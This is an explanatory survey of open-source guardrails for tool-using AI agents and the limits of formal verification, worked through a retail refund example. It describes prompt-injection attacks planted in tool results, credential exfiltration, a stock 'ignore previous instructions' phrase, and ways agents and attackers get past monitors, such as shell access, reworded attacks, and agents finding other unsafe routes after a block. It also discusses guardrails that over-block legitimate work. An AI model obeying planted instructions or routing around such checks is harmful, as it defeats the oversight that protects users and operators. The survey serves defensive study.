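# Open-source guardrails for AI agents and the obstacles to formal verification

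## What an agent guardrail checks, and what formal verification adds

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a task step by step by calling tools, which are functions that can search a database, send an email, edit a file or move money. An agent guardrail is software outside the model that checks what the agent reads, writes or does, and can block or change it. Many guardrails use trained classifiers or hand-written rules. Others borrow from formal verification, which uses proof or exhaustive search to establish whether a system meets a precise specification.

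Agents need such checks more than chatbots do, because a tool call can do damage that nobody can take back.

A guardrail counts as open source when its code is public under a licence that permits reuse. This includes both maintained products, such as NVIDIA's *NeMo Guardrails*, a toolkit with numbered releases and its own documentation, and prototypes that research groups post alongside papers and may never update.

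### The agent loop and its interception points

An agent runs in a loop. The developer tells the model which tools exist and what arguments each one takes. The model then either replies in text or produces a tool call, a structured request that names a function and gives its arguments. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the developer's code or the provider's server executes the request, and the model never runs anything itself. The result goes back into the conversation, and the model reads it before its next step.

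That handover leaves a gap between request and execution where a guardrail can run. A guardrail can also check the user's message before it reaches the model, looking for an attempt to talk the agent out of its instructions. It can check retrieved content, meaning documents and tool results, where an attacker may have planted instructions (a prompt injection), and it can check the model's reply before the user sees it. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* lists all of these as separate kinds of "rail", along with one that steers the course of a conversation. *MAS-Guard* (2026) adds another checkpoint, when an application registers a new tool with the agent.

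If the developer has fixed the agent's steps in advance as a graph, a program can check every route through it and reject the design before anyone uses the agent. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and classed 15 as checking before execution and 8 as checking at run time. Most of the 15 need a finite workflow defined in advance. An agent that chooses its steps as it runs has no such graph, so a run-time check has to examine each call as it is made and cannot examine calls the model has not yet produced.

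According to NVIDIA, input and output rails are the most common. Both check text, so they can miss a wrong refund that comes with a polite reply. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for recording what agents do, argues that tool-using agents also need checks on arguments, the state of the task and downstream effects. Formal methods are also easiest to apply to tool calls, because a call is already structured data. A program can compare its function name, order number and payment ID with a database without interpreting a sentence. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), each guardrail receives the agent's current plan, the proposed call and its arguments, then allows the call, blocks it or returns a correction. If the agent runs out of retries, the guardrail blocks the call permanently and hands the history to a person.

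### A retail agent with three rules

Consider a shop's customer-service agent that can look up orders and issue refunds. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built one as a benchmark, with 500 customers, 1,000 orders, 15 tools (7 of which change the database) and a policy in plain English. Other researchers have since reused the policy, for example in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025). Three of its rules cover most of what a guardrail has to deal with:

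1. Authenticate the customer, by email address or by name and zip code, before reading an order.
2. Refund only to the original payment method or to a gift card on the customer's account.
3. List the details of any change, and obtain an explicit yes before making it.

Even rules this plain leave room for interpretation. The original text asked for confirmation before "consequential actions that update the database", so a programmer would have to decide which actions are consequential. The successor benchmark, *τ²-Bench* (2025), removes that decision by changing the wording to "any action that updates the database".

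The tools enforce only part of the policy. The function that exchanges items, whose code Yao and colleagues print, rejects an order that has not arrived and a payment method missing from the account of the order's owner. It does not check whether the person in the conversation is that owner or has agreed to the exchange. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can also pass the benchmark after issuing a return without asking the user, because the scoring mainly compares the final database with the expected one.

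*LedgerAgent* (2026) describes a case where the refund rule applies. A customer who received two tablets wants to return the more expensive one, at $989.70, and have it refunded to a credit card. The agent finds the account by name and zip code, reads the customer's four orders and offers a refund to the Mastercard, and the customer agrees. But the customer paid with a gift card, so the policy forbids refunding the Mastercard even with the customer's agreement.

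Terms from formal methods apply fairly directly to this conversation. The *policy* is the set of rules that determines which tool calls the agent may make, and when. A *predicate* is a yes-or-no test that a rule uses. For example, "this order belongs to this customer" is true of the tablet order, and "this is the original payment method" is false of the Mastercard. The *trace* is the recorded sequence of tool calls and their results, here from the account lookup through the profile and the four orders. A *temporal property* is a rule about order or timing across the trace, such as the rules that authentication must come before reading an order and confirmation before a change. The refund rule isn't temporal, because a guardrail can check it using only the call and the database, without any history.

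Under a careful version of the confirmation rule, an earlier yes counts only if it was for the same order, items and payment method, and the agent has not already used it. *LeanGuard* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026), a guardrail tested on the same retail tasks, ties each confirmation to the exact call and accepts it only once.

Each time the agent breaks one of these rules, it does so at a particular call, which a guardrail can refuse. *Kairos* (2026) notes that a monitor limited to releasing or refusing actions can enforce only rules of this kind.

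### Four formal methods

The usual program for checking an agent's calls is a rule engine, which evaluates one call against the written rules and returns allow or deny, but doesn't prove anything about the rules themselves.

An SMT solver (the letters stand for "satisfiability modulo theories") decides whether any values make a logical formula over numbers, strings and other data true. Take the refund rule, for an order $o$, an authenticated customer $c$ and a payment method $m$:

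$$\text{allow}(o,c,m) \iff m = \text{original}(o) \,\lor\, \big(\text{giftcard}(m) \land m \in \text{account}(c)\big)$$

A developer can use the solver to check whether this rule ever allows a refund to a payment method that is not on the customer's account. It does, and the solver can return an example in which the order belongs to somebody else and was paid for with that person's card. The rule allows this refund because the formula has no condition on who owns the order. If the developer adds the condition $\text{owner}(o) = c$, the solver can still find a case in which the customer has since deleted the original card from the account. That refund may be fine, but the shop has to decide. A rule engine with the first version of the rule would have approved both refunds without alerting anyone to either case.

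Model checking automatically searches the states of a model for a path that breaks a property. A model of the retail agent might record whether the customer has authenticated, what they have confirmed and whether a refund has gone out. The search could find a path on which the agent issues a confirmed refund, does not receive the payment system's reply, tries again and pays twice.

A runtime monitor follows only the current trace, without such a search, and reports or blocks a violation when it occurs. For the authentication rule, it only needs to remember which customer, if any, has authenticated.

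A proof assistant, such as Lean, lets people write programs together with proofs about them, and checks every step of the proofs. Sankar and colleagues wrote their guardrail in Lean and proved that, for every possible history, the program that evaluates a temporal rule returns "true" exactly when the history satisfies the rule's mathematical definition. Lean checks these proofs when the developer builds the policy, so the checking doesn't delay tool calls.

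### Deterministic, proved, safe

People describing guardrails often conflate three claims: that the check is deterministic, that someone has proved something about the rules, and that the agent is safe.

A deterministic check returns the same verdict whenever it gets the same call and the same facts. This is useful for testing and audits, but it also means that an error in a rule produces the same wrong verdict every time. If the developer leaves out the words "on the customer's account" and permits refunds to any gift card, the guardrail will always approve refunds to an attacker's gift card. Sankar and colleagues open their paper with a similar attack, in which text planted in a tool result leads a retail agent to put an attacker's gift card into an exchange.

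*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) separates predicates that a program can settle from recorded data, such as whether a day's transfers to one recipient exceed a cap, from semantic ones, such as whether an email contains personal information. Only a fallible judge can evaluate the semantic kind, and a deterministic rule that relies on that judge inherits its mistakes.

A theorem covers only what it states. An SMT query about refunds checks the rules, whereas the Lean theorem of Sankar and colleagues is about the program that evaluates the rules, so it would hold even for a bad policy. They formalised (translated from English into Lean) only the part of each policy that a check on tool calls can enforce. A language model helped draft the translation, which they corrected by hand, and they acknowledge that the proofs do not catch errors or omissions in it. *Agenra* (2026), another design with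 a core in Lean, also lists what it assumes without proof: the Python code that carries calls to the core, the declarations of where data comes from, the scanners' results and the behaviour of the tools.

Nobody has yet proved a whole agent safe in this way. Dantas and colleagues conclude that no system gives formally grounded guarantees for an agent's task-level plan, and Ray warns that "certified", as the paper uses the word, does not mean "universal semantic safety". One reason is that an agent can do harm through its reply alone, without making a forbidden tool call, for example by misstating the returns policy to a customer. When Sankar and colleagues tested customer-service and travel agents against such attacks, the attacks succeeded in 41.0% of episodes without the guardrail and 30.2% with it.

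Blocking bad calls does not get the customer's task done, either. Dantas and colleagues report one experiment on τ-bench in which a guardrail blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, however, agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and safely, because they found other unsafe routes. The reviewers themselves ask for a replication before anyone relies on the result.

### The two conditions of any guarantee

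A formally checked guardrail can support the narrower but still useful promise that the agent will not carry out a tool call the policy forbids. Sankar and colleagues state its two conditions: every consequential tool call must pass through the check, and the facts the check reads must be true.

Coverage is incomplete when the agent has another way to act. If the retail agent can also run shell commands on the machine that holds the shop's database, it could alter a refund record without calling the return function, and a guardrail that watches for that function would miss the change. *Kairos* notes that monitors at the layer that dispatches tool calls capture only the actions an agent declares, and it monitors the host machine's input and output channels instead. Sankar and colleagues keep the guardrail at the tool layer and have it refuse any call whose effect it cannot determine, including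 general shell commands. This is safer, but it prevents the agent from doing some legitimate work.

The condition about facts is harder to meet than it looks. If a tool result contains the sentence "the customer has already approved this", the guardrail must not act on it, even though the model may well do so. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) therefore takes its facts from the description of the action, the authentication system and a separate record of the agent's execution. In the design of Sankar and colleagues, the guardrail takes a snapshot of the live database before each decision and fails closed, meaning it denies the call whenever a fact is missing or malformed.

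Some of the facts a guardrail needs are not stored in a database. A customer's consent, for example, is given in a chat message and has to be converted into a yes or a no. In the retail experiments of Sankar and colleagues, a separate language-model call stood in for a trusted confirmation screen, and their audit found cases where it had generated incorrect evidence of confirmation. The monitor in *Agenra* checks that a reviewer's approval exists and has not already been used for another call, but not whether the reviewer judged correctly. The retail policy's authentication rule has a similar weakness, since anyone who knows a customer's name and zip code satisfies it. A stranger with those details can make the predicate "this customer is authenticated" true and read the customer's orders, even though the guardrail has applied the rule correctly.

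## Guardrails that use trained classifiers and language-model judges

These guardrails run a second model alongside the agent. The second model scores text or a proposed tool call, and the guardrail allows or blocks it by comparing the score with a threshold.

The second model can be a classifier, a network trained to output a probability for each kind of risk. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), the paper on a set of guard models from Ant Group, shows one scoring a message that tells an agent to ignore its instructions, read a password file and some database credentials, and send them to an outside address. The classifier gave probabilities of 99.83% for prompt injection, 98.92% for dangerous operations and 97.45% for theft of sensitive information, but under 0.1% for malicious code and for resource abuse. It flags a message if any score exceeds 50%. A developer who lowers that threshold will catch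 more attacks but also block more messages from honest customers.

A judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to give a verdict. The one in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) receives the user's request, up to 20 earlier steps, the full arguments of the proposed tool call and a description of the tool, and returns "Allow" or "Block". It fails closed, so errors, timeouts and unreadable answers also block the call. This judge has no numeric threshold, and its strictness depends on the wording of the prompt. In *LlamaFirewall* (2025), the paper on Meta's guardrail system, Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues instruct their judge to assume the agent's action is fine when in doubt.

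Developers of these guardrails mostly report recall (the share of attacks caught), precision (the share of alarms that were right) and F1, which combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

For an agent, the false-alarm rate, meaning the share of harmless inputs that the guardrail flags, matters at least as much.

### False alarms over a 30-step task

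Suppose the retail agent needs 30 tool calls to sort out a customer's orders, and the guardrail wrongly flags 1% of harmless calls. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm during the task is

$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^{30} \approx 0.26$$

The guardrail would wrongly flag about one honest customer in four at least once. If it also scanned every tool result, there would be 60 checks and the chance would rise to 45%. Without those scans, it could wrongly flag only about one call in 3,000 to keep the chance for the whole task down to 1%.

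Treating the errors as independent is a simplification. If they cluster in a few awkward tasks, fewer customers are affected, and if all 30 checks always fail together, the share affected is back to 1%. However the errors are distributed, the share can't exceed 30%. Clustered errors are harder to recover from, though, because retrying doesn't help. For example, NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails can cache the verdicts of its guard models, and a cached mistake will come back whenever the agent submits the same text.

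False-alarm rates vary a great deal with what the guardrail is reading. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports false alarms on 0.1% of harmless prompts for Llama Guard 4, Meta's content-safety model, 0.6% for Meta's PromptGuard and 2.2% for OpenAI's moderation service. If each task involved 30 independent checks, a 0.1% rate would cause at least one false alarm in 3% of tasks, and a 2.2% rate would do so in about half. These rates are for prompts, but agents produce other kinds of text. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tested agents that act in a physical setting. Llama Guard raised false alarms on 2.7% of safe tasks when it checked what the agent perceived and on 18.4% when it checked the agent's plan.

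Guardrails can flag ordinary business text and actions as threats. The defence in *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) wrongly flagged 5.7% of harmless retrieved documents, mostly because they contained instruction-like language, as technical manuals do. A shop's returns policy also consists mostly of instructions. *StepGuard* (2026) sorted 307 false alarms by cause and found that 43.6% were harmless uses of sensitive tools, a category that would include almost every refund the retail agent makes.

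### LlamaFirewall

Meta released LlamaFirewall as open source in April 2025 and uses it in production. It has three parts.

PromptGuard 2 is a small classifier that scans user messages and tool results for explicit jailbreak phrasing, such as an order to ignore previous instructions. Its predecessor was also meant to detect subtler attempts to redirect an agent, but it flagged too much harmless text without access to the user's request, so Meta limited PromptGuard 2 to explicit jailbreaks. On Meta's private English test set, with the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless prompts, the larger of PromptGuard 2's two versions caught 97.5% of attacks, while the predecessor caught 21.2%.

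AlignmentCheck, which Meta labels experimental, is a language-model judge meant to catch subtler attacks. After each action, it receives the user's goal, the earlier steps and the new action with the agent's stated reasoning, and judges whether the action serves the goal. In one of Meta's examples, a user asks an agent to visit the websites of two people, Dora and Eve, and send them feedback. The judge passes the visit to Dora's site but flags the next visit, to a site nobody had mentioned. AlignmentCheck needs a capable model. With Llama 4 Maverick, it caught over 83% of hijacked agents on Meta's own benchmark with 2.5% false alarms, while the smallest models raised many more false alarms. In another of Meta's examples, a model with one billion parameters reached the right verdict, but its explanation referred to product searches when the suspicious action was listing the user's saved apartments.

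CodeShield checks the code an agent writes against patterns for known weaknesses, such as a database query built by inserting the user's text directly. It does this without running the code or calling a model. On a hand-labelled set, 96% of its alarms were correct and it found 79% of the insecure code. The retail agent writes no code, so it would not need CodeShield.

Meta tested the first two parts on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in which an attacker plants instructions in tool results.

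| | No guardrail | PromptGuard 2 | AlignmentCheck | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 17.6% | 7.5% | 2.9% | 1.75% |
| Tasks completed when not under attack | 47.7% | 47.0% | 43.1% | 42.7% |

These are Meta's own figures, and they come from replaying stored conversations rather than running agents with the guardrail switched on. Chennabasappa and colleagues used conversations from ten models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, which were already old in 2025, and used a 2025 model as the judge. They counted a successful attack as prevented if a scanner flagged it at any point, and a completed harmless task as failed if a scanner flagged it. So the test can't show how an agent would recover from a block, or how an attacker would adapt to one. It also used a single style of attack, and Meta's researchers acknowledge that PromptGuard alone may do worse against other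 styles.

In the second row of the table, the fall from 47.7% to 42.7% means that the two scanners together raised false alarms on about one in nine of the harmless tasks that agents had completed. AlignmentCheck caused most of these false alarms, flagging roughly 10% of tasks on its own, compared with 2.5% on Meta's other benchmark. The gap could arise because AlignmentCheck checks every step of a task, although the two benchmarks also differ in other ways.

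Later work gives reasons to discount the AgentDojo result. The tool-result filter in *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) caught 99.5% of AgentDojo's attacks with no false alarms, which suggests that the benchmark has become too easy to separate good defences from adequate ones. *Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks* (2025), an outside evaluation that included AlignmentCheck, classes AgentDojo and the two other main benchmarks of planted instructions as static, meaning that their attacks do not adapt to the defence.

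PromptGuard has performed worse in outside tests. In the *SingGuard-NSFA* tests, PromptGuard 2 caught 24.9% of risky queries drawn from public datasets and 11.9% of those in Ant Group's own set. Ant Group is a competitor, and its sets include requests for malware and other content that PromptGuard 2 was not designed to detect. *GuardrailAgent*, which doesn't specify the version, tested only jailbreaks and found that PromptGuard caught every example of some types of attack and none of others.

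### Scripts and validators around the models

LlamaFirewall supplies detectors. NeMo Guardrails and Guardrails AI mainly supply the frame that runs detectors and decides what happens when one of them fires.

NVIDIA offers NeMo Guardrails as an open-source library and as a packaged microservice. The newest version in NVIDIA's *Release Notes* is 0.22.0. GitPedia's *NVIDIA-NeMo/Guardrails* (2026), an unofficial mirror of the repository, dates that version to 22 May 2026. Version 0.22.0 no longer requires LangChain, a popular framework for building language-model applications, and includes documentation on anonymous usage reporting and how to turn it off.

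Developers script conversations for the toolkit as *flows* in a language called Colang. For the shop, a developer could list several ways of asking for a refund under one label, then write a flow for that label that calls a function to check whether the customer has authenticated and asks for an email address if not. The steps of the flow run as written, but in the usual set-up a language model decides which label a new message gets, so a customer who asks for money back in unexpected words may never enter the flow.

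Other rails are either model-based or deterministic. One sends text to a content-safety model such as NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety Guard and returns a refusal in the user's language. Another, added in *NVIDIA-NeMo/Guardrails v0.14.0*, looks for injected code without calling a model. It uses YARA, a pattern-matching tool that security analysts use to find malware. The same configuration can contain both kinds of rail, so a buyer can't infer much from the toolkit's name about whether a particular check is deterministic.

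The company Guardrails AI makes a library of the same name, which is built from *validators*. A validator tests one property of a model's output, such as whether it contains personal data, and the developer chooses what happens if the test fails. In one documented case, the library replaces a name and an email address with placeholders. With the "reask" option, it sends the model an error message and requests another answer. *OnFail Actions* gives an example in which the model has replied "damn you!" and the library sends that reply back with the error message.

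Retrying suits a rude reply, because the customer has not yet seen it. It is a worse idea for a blocked refund, because the agent gets another chance to find arguments that pass the check. In the experiment that Dantas and colleagues reported, agents found unsafe ways around a block. Guardrails AI's *error remediation* recommends raising an exception in complex applications, so that the developer's code decides what to do next. NVIDIA's toolkit has been able to call Guardrails AI's validators since *NVIDIA-NeMo/Guardrails v0.16.0* (2025). Chennabasappa and colleagues describe Guardrails AI as only partially open source and tied to a commercial roadmap, though they were presenting an alternative to it.

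### What an F1 score leaves out

SingGuard-NSFA, released in July 2026, was designed for agents from the start. Help Net Security's *SingGuard-NSFA* notes that it is free on GitHub. Its four models range from 0.8 billion to 9 billion parameters and run in two modes. The fast mode takes about 50 milliseconds to produce the scores described at the start of this section. The slow mode takes several seconds to write an analysis and then name the risks it has found, which helps people review the decision.

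Ant Group's taxonomy has 185 variants of risk in seven domains, five for what users ask and two for what agents answer. The developers sorted the domains by whether they threaten confidentiality, integrity or availability, the traditional goals of computer security. *AgentDoG* (2026), the paper on an earlier guard model, argues for separately describing where each risk comes from, how the agent fails and what harm results. It objects that lists like Ant Group's mix sources of risk, such as prompt injection, with ways of failing, such as unauthorised access. Ant Group's own comparison found that its taxonomy covers 8 of the 17 agent threats listed by OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. Detecting the other nine requires more than a single message.

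The 9-billion-parameter model, in slow mode, reached an F1 of 97.0% on Ant Group's set of user queries and 98.3% on its set of agent responses. Language models had generated both sets by much the same process as the training data, although with different prompts and after the removal of near-duplicates. On queries adapted from five public datasets, F1 fell to 91.3%. (Help Net Security gives F1 above 94% for all three sets, which is wrong for this one.)

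A guardrail can have an F1 score of 91.3% and still raise many false alarms, because F1 doesn't count the harmless messages it correctly lets through. The public-dataset test had 2,315 risky queries and 1,120 harmless ones. Given the published precision of 85.8% and recall of 97.6%, the model must have flagged about 375 of the harmless queries, or one in three. The same calculation gives about 4% for Ant Group's own query set. The harmless queries in the public test came from datasets built for security research, so they probably look more suspicious than a typical customer's message.

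### Judging against the shop's own policy

General safety categories do not include a shop's own rules, and a guard model trained on those categories adapts poorly to such rules. For example, none of Ant Group's 185 variants is a refund to the wrong card. *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) cites a tribunal ruling that held Air Canada responsible for refunds its chatbot had wrongly offered. In the paper's tests, Llama Guard 3 scored an F1 of 13.1% when given custom rules of that sort.

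Hoover and colleagues' own model, DynaGuard, takes the policy as an input. A developer supplies the rules in plain English together with the conversation, and the model returns pass or fail. It can reason at length before the verdict, or give the verdict first and explain it afterwards. They trained it on tens of thousands of generated policies, with rules such as "Obtain consent from the user before executing the database insert tool". To label the training conversations, they had GPT-4o judge each rule separately, because language models judge rules best that way, and then trained DynaGuard to judge the whole policy at once. On a separate test set, the largest version reached an F1 of 73.1%.

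When Hoover and colleagues gave the explanations to another model that had broken its instructions, that model's accuracy on an instruction-following test rose from 57.3% to 63.8%.

A model like this could still be basing its verdicts on alarming content instead of applying the policy's rules. *LPG* (2026), a paper on a rival guard model, describes a test that removes from the policy every rule a conversation breaks, then checks whether the verdict changes from fail to pass. A shop could run the same test on its own policy before trusting any guardrail of this kind.

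*GuardAgent* (Xiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to write a program that decides whether an agent's actions meet a set of safety requirements. It receives the requirements in English, a description of the agent and a log of what the agent has done. It first drafts a plan to pick out the key terms in the requirements, find the parts that concern this user and the parts that concern this action, and compare the two. It then turns the plan into Python code, using ready-made functions and examples from earlier cases, and runs the code to get the verdict.

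Xiang and colleagues ran the code-writing guardrail and a plain judge on the same underlying models, so the comparison is fair. On 316 requests for hospital data, where doctors, nurses and administrators may each read different databases, GPT-4 classified 97.5% correctly as a plain judge and 98.7% when it wrote code. Writing code improved the reasons more than this small gain in accuracy. The code-writing version correctly named everything the user was not allowed to read in 97.5% of the forbidden requests, while the judge did so in 67.9%. In one failure, a plain judge added the diagnosis database to the list a nurse could read, although the rules did not include it, and then granted access.

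On a second benchmark, with six rules for web agents such as no car rental without a driving licence, GPT-4 was right in 90.0% of cases when it wrote code and 82.5% when it acted as a judge. The code-writing version still missed a fifth of the violations, often because the model did not recognise that a broad rule about films, music and videos applied to the request. The code runs deterministically, but the model writes new code for each case and can leave out a rule.

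Xiang and colleagues also tried putting the rules in the agent's own instructions instead of in a separate guardrail. The hospital agent, running on GPT-4, then correctly answered only 3.2% of the permitted requests, compared with 100% with the guardrail. The result is extreme and the model is old, but this is some evidence for keeping the check outside the agent.

### The case for guardrails that read meaning

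Some guardrail checks require interpreting language, which a database lookup can't do. If a customer who is asked to confirm a refund replies "fine, if that's the only way", a person or a model has to decide whether that means yes. Planted instructions can be worded in endless ways, so no list of forbidden phrases can cover them all. Ray separates semantic predicates like these from the ones a program can settle, and checking them requires a guardrail that can interpret language.

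The other advantage is that these guardrails require little preparation. DynaGuard accepts a policy in plain English, which most developers will already have. In Meta's tests, AlignmentCheck reduced attacks with its standard prompt and no examples from the agents it was checking. GuardAgent needs no training, although it was given one to three handwritten worked examples for each benchmark. Chennabasappa and colleagues contrast this with CaMeL, a deterministic defence that depends on security policies written in advance and, in their view, transfers poorly between deployments. Without a guardrail that is this easy to set up, a small company may well have none.

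### Errors without a bound, and rules about order

A guardrail's measured error rate holds for new traffic only if that traffic resembles the test sample, so nobody can say how often the guardrail will be wrong in future. Llama Guard's false alarms, for example, rose almost sevenfold when the same model was used at a different stage of an agent's work.

Attackers make this worse because they choose what to send. PromptGuard 2 misses about one attack in 40 on Meta's test set. If each new wording independently had a one-in-40 chance of getting past it, an attacker who tried 30 would get at least one through 53% of the time. Since the model is public, an attacker can also test wordings on their own copy before sending any.

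Classifiers and judges are particularly weak at enforcing rules about the order of actions. SingGuard-NSFA examines one message at a time, so it can't check whether the customer authenticated earlier. A judge that also receives earlier steps does better, but only within its window. With a window of 20 earlier steps, a judge checking step 25 of a task receives steps 5 to 24. If the customer authenticated at step 2, the judge must either block an honest refund or allow it without evidence of authentication. A longer window would fix that example, but not errors in the judge's reasoning. The hard cases that Hoover and colleagues list in their benchmark include precise counting and rules that require several logical steps across a conversation. In *StepGuard*'s analysis of 268 missed violations, risks that built up over several steps accounted for 17.5%, and mistakes about authorisation or privacy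 for another 17.5%.

The example of the customer with the two tablets shows how a judge can work as designed and still let a bad refund through. AlignmentCheck compares actions with the user's goal, and this customer wanted a refund to the Mastercard. The gift card in the order record rules out that refund, but it appears in a tool result, and Meta keeps tool results away from the judge so that attackers cannot use them to manipulate it.

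## Guardrails that evaluate written rules on each tool call

A rule engine can block the Mastercard refund that a judge would let through. The engine checks each tool call against written rules and the shop's records, so neither the customer's wishes nor the agent's reasoning affects the decision.

### How a rule engine reaches a verdict

When the agent proposes a call, the engine holds it and gathers the facts that the rules refer to, such as the arguments, the authenticated customer and the order record. It then evaluates the rules. If one rule permits the call and another prohibits it, the prohibition usually takes precedence. The engine returns allow or deny, often with a reason that the agent can use to try something else.

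Datalog, a language of if-then rules that comes from database research, suits this job. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues use it in FORGE, the monitor they present in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. In their notation, the refund rule could look like this:

```
Allow(a) :- Refund(a, o, m), Authenticated(c), Owner(o, c), Original(o, m).
Allow(a) :- Refund(a, o, m), Authenticated(c), Owner(o, c),
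            GiftCard(m), OnAccount(m, c).
Deny(a)  :- Refund(a, o, m), not Confirmed(o, m).
```

The sign `:-` means "if", and a comma means "and". The first rule permits action *a* if it refunds order *o* to payment method *m*, the authenticated customer *c* owns the order, and *m* is the method that paid for it. The second permits a refund to any gift card on the customer's account. The third prohibits a refund unless the customer has confirmed that order and that method. (A real rule would also name the items.)

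In the example of the customer with the two tablets, the agent proposes to refund $989.70 to the Mastercard. The prohibition does not apply because the customer has authenticated, owns the order and has agreed to the Mastercard. But the first permission fails because the order was paid for with a gift card, and the second fails because a Mastercard is not a gift card. Neither "allow" nor "deny" follows from the facts, so FORGE uses the default the developer chose. For refunds, the sensible default is to deny.

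If the agent now proposes the gift card instead, the first permission applies, but so does the prohibition, because the customer has agreed only to the Mastercard. FORGE denies the call again. Once the customer agrees to the gift card, the prohibition no longer applies, and FORGE allows the same call.

Datalog treats any fact that it can't find or derive as false. When a rule permits an action, missing data leads to refusal, since a missing order record means no permission. But missing data can also stop a prohibition from applying. If a rule denies refunds on orders that the fraud team has flagged, and the fraud system is down, the missing flag counts as "not flagged" and the refund can go through.

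### Rules that stop listed actions

Some engines have only prohibitions and allow any action that no rule mentions. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) defines a language in which each rule has a trigger, a list of predicates and one or more enforcement actions. In the paper's example, the trigger is a bank transfer, the predicate is that the recipient is not a family member, and the enforcement action is to ask the user. A rule can also stop the agent, run a fixed action in place of the planned one, or have the language model reconsider its plan. The predicates are ordinary Python functions. For the refund rule, the developer would write a function that looks up the order and compares payment methods, and the AgentSpec rule would only specify when to run it.

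Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec in three domains, first with rules they wrote by hand and then with rules from OpenAI's o1 model.

| Domain | Handwritten rules | Rules written by o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that runs code, 25 kinds of risk | Flagged 333 of 422 programs | Stopped 87.26% of risky programs |
| Household robot, 10 kinds of hazard | No hazardous task completed, compared with up to 78.57% in a category without rules | Precision 95.56%, recall 70.96% |
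| Self-driving car, 8 scenarios | Obeyed the law in all 8 | Obeyed the law in 5 |

Wang and colleagues summarise the code result as over 90%, but the rules flagged 333 of 422 programs, or 79%. The higher figure fits if two categories are left out, which makes the result 333 of 364, or 91%. The agent wrote 58 programs in those categories and, on inspection, none contained the flaw it had been told to include. The rules did badly on side-channel vulnerabilities, flagging 3 of 25 programs. They also raised false alarms. Wang and colleagues inspected the 333 flagged programs and judged 58 harmless.

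The household rules reduced the share of safe tasks completed only slightly, from 58.62% to 54.26%. Twelve rules covered 250 risky cases, and a single rule about pouring liquids covered 96 of them. But Wang and colleagues developed the handwritten rules for the code agent from descriptions of the risks in the benchmark, and took those for the car from earlier work on the same scenarios. These scores therefore show how well rules work when their author knows in advance what the rules will be tested on. They also say that o1's rules stopped 95.56% of risky household cases, but the share of risky cases stopped is the recall, which they report as 70.96%.

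Invariant, an open-source analyser from the company Invariant Labs, likewise blocks only what a rule describes. Its rule language borrows from Python, Datalog and Rego, a policy language for cloud systems. A rule raises an error if the trace contains a certain pattern, which can span several calls. One example rule forbids the agent from emailing outsiders after it has read the user's inbox. In the rule, an arrow between the two calls means that data from the first could have flowed into the second.

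The current version runs as a proxy between the application and its model provider or tool servers, so developers need to change little in the agent. According to Invariant Labs' *Securing Agents with Rules*, they can send the rules with each model request or set them once for every agent behind the same gateway.

In *AI Agents with Formal Security Guarantees*, Invariant's developers claim a "formal guarantee that none of the rules specified in the policy are violated" whenever the analyser passes an action. The guarantee covers the rules as written, which may not match what the person who wrote them intended.

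An example in the package description of Invariant Guardrails 0.3.5 shows the difference. The rule is supposed to stop emails to addresses outside the company, which it describes with the pattern `.*@[^ourcompany.com$].*`. But the square brackets match a single character that isn't listed inside them, so the pattern matches only addresses where the first character after the @ does not occur in "ourcompany.com". The rule blocks an email to gmail.com, but not one to outlook.com, yahoo.com or attacker.com, because *o*, *y* and *a* occur in the company's address. The analyser would pass those emails without breaking its guarantee, because the rule as written doesn't forbid them.

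Invariant's rules can also call classifiers. Another example rule in the same description blocks an email if the agent has read a web page that a prompt-injection detector scored above 0.7. If the detector gives a malicious page a score of 0.6, the rule does not block the email.

### Rules that allow only listed actions

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) has the opposite default and blocks every call that no rule allows. It is designed to enforce least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the permissions its task requires. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments. For example, a rule might allow Slack messages only if the recipient is the user. Progent evaluates rules that forbid calls before those that allow them. A blocked call normally returns an error message so the agent can try another way, but a rule can instead stop the agent or bring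 in the user.

Different tasks need different permissions, so a language model writes a policy for each task from the user's request, before the agent has read anything an attacker could have planted. The model can propose changes as the agent gathers more information. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. The first policy allows the agent only to search for that email. The list includes posting a summary of recent emails to the user's Slack, so the model proposes allowing the tools needed for that as well. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, and a model that is misled by it might propose allowing the forwarding too.

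Progent's current version uses an SMT solver, Z3, to control these changes. The solver doesn't decide individual calls. It compares the proposed policy $P'$ with the existing policy $P$ and checks whether

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

where $A(P)$ is the set of all calls that $P$ allows. If every call under the new policy was already allowed, Progent applies the change automatically. Otherwise, the change needs approval. Restricting Slack messages to the user's own account passes automatically, whereas permission to send email does not. Planted text therefore can't widen the agent's permissions unless somebody approves the change.

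On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On another benchmark, ASB, Progent cut the success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. But in these experiments, Shi and colleagues had the approver accept every change, to imitate a careless user. The solver's check therefore prevented nothing, and the results mostly measure how well GPT-4o writes policies. On AgentDojo, 2.5% of attacks succeeded when the first policy was never changed, and none succeeded when a person reviewed every policy and extension. Only 6% of the proposed changes needed approval, so such reviews may be practical.

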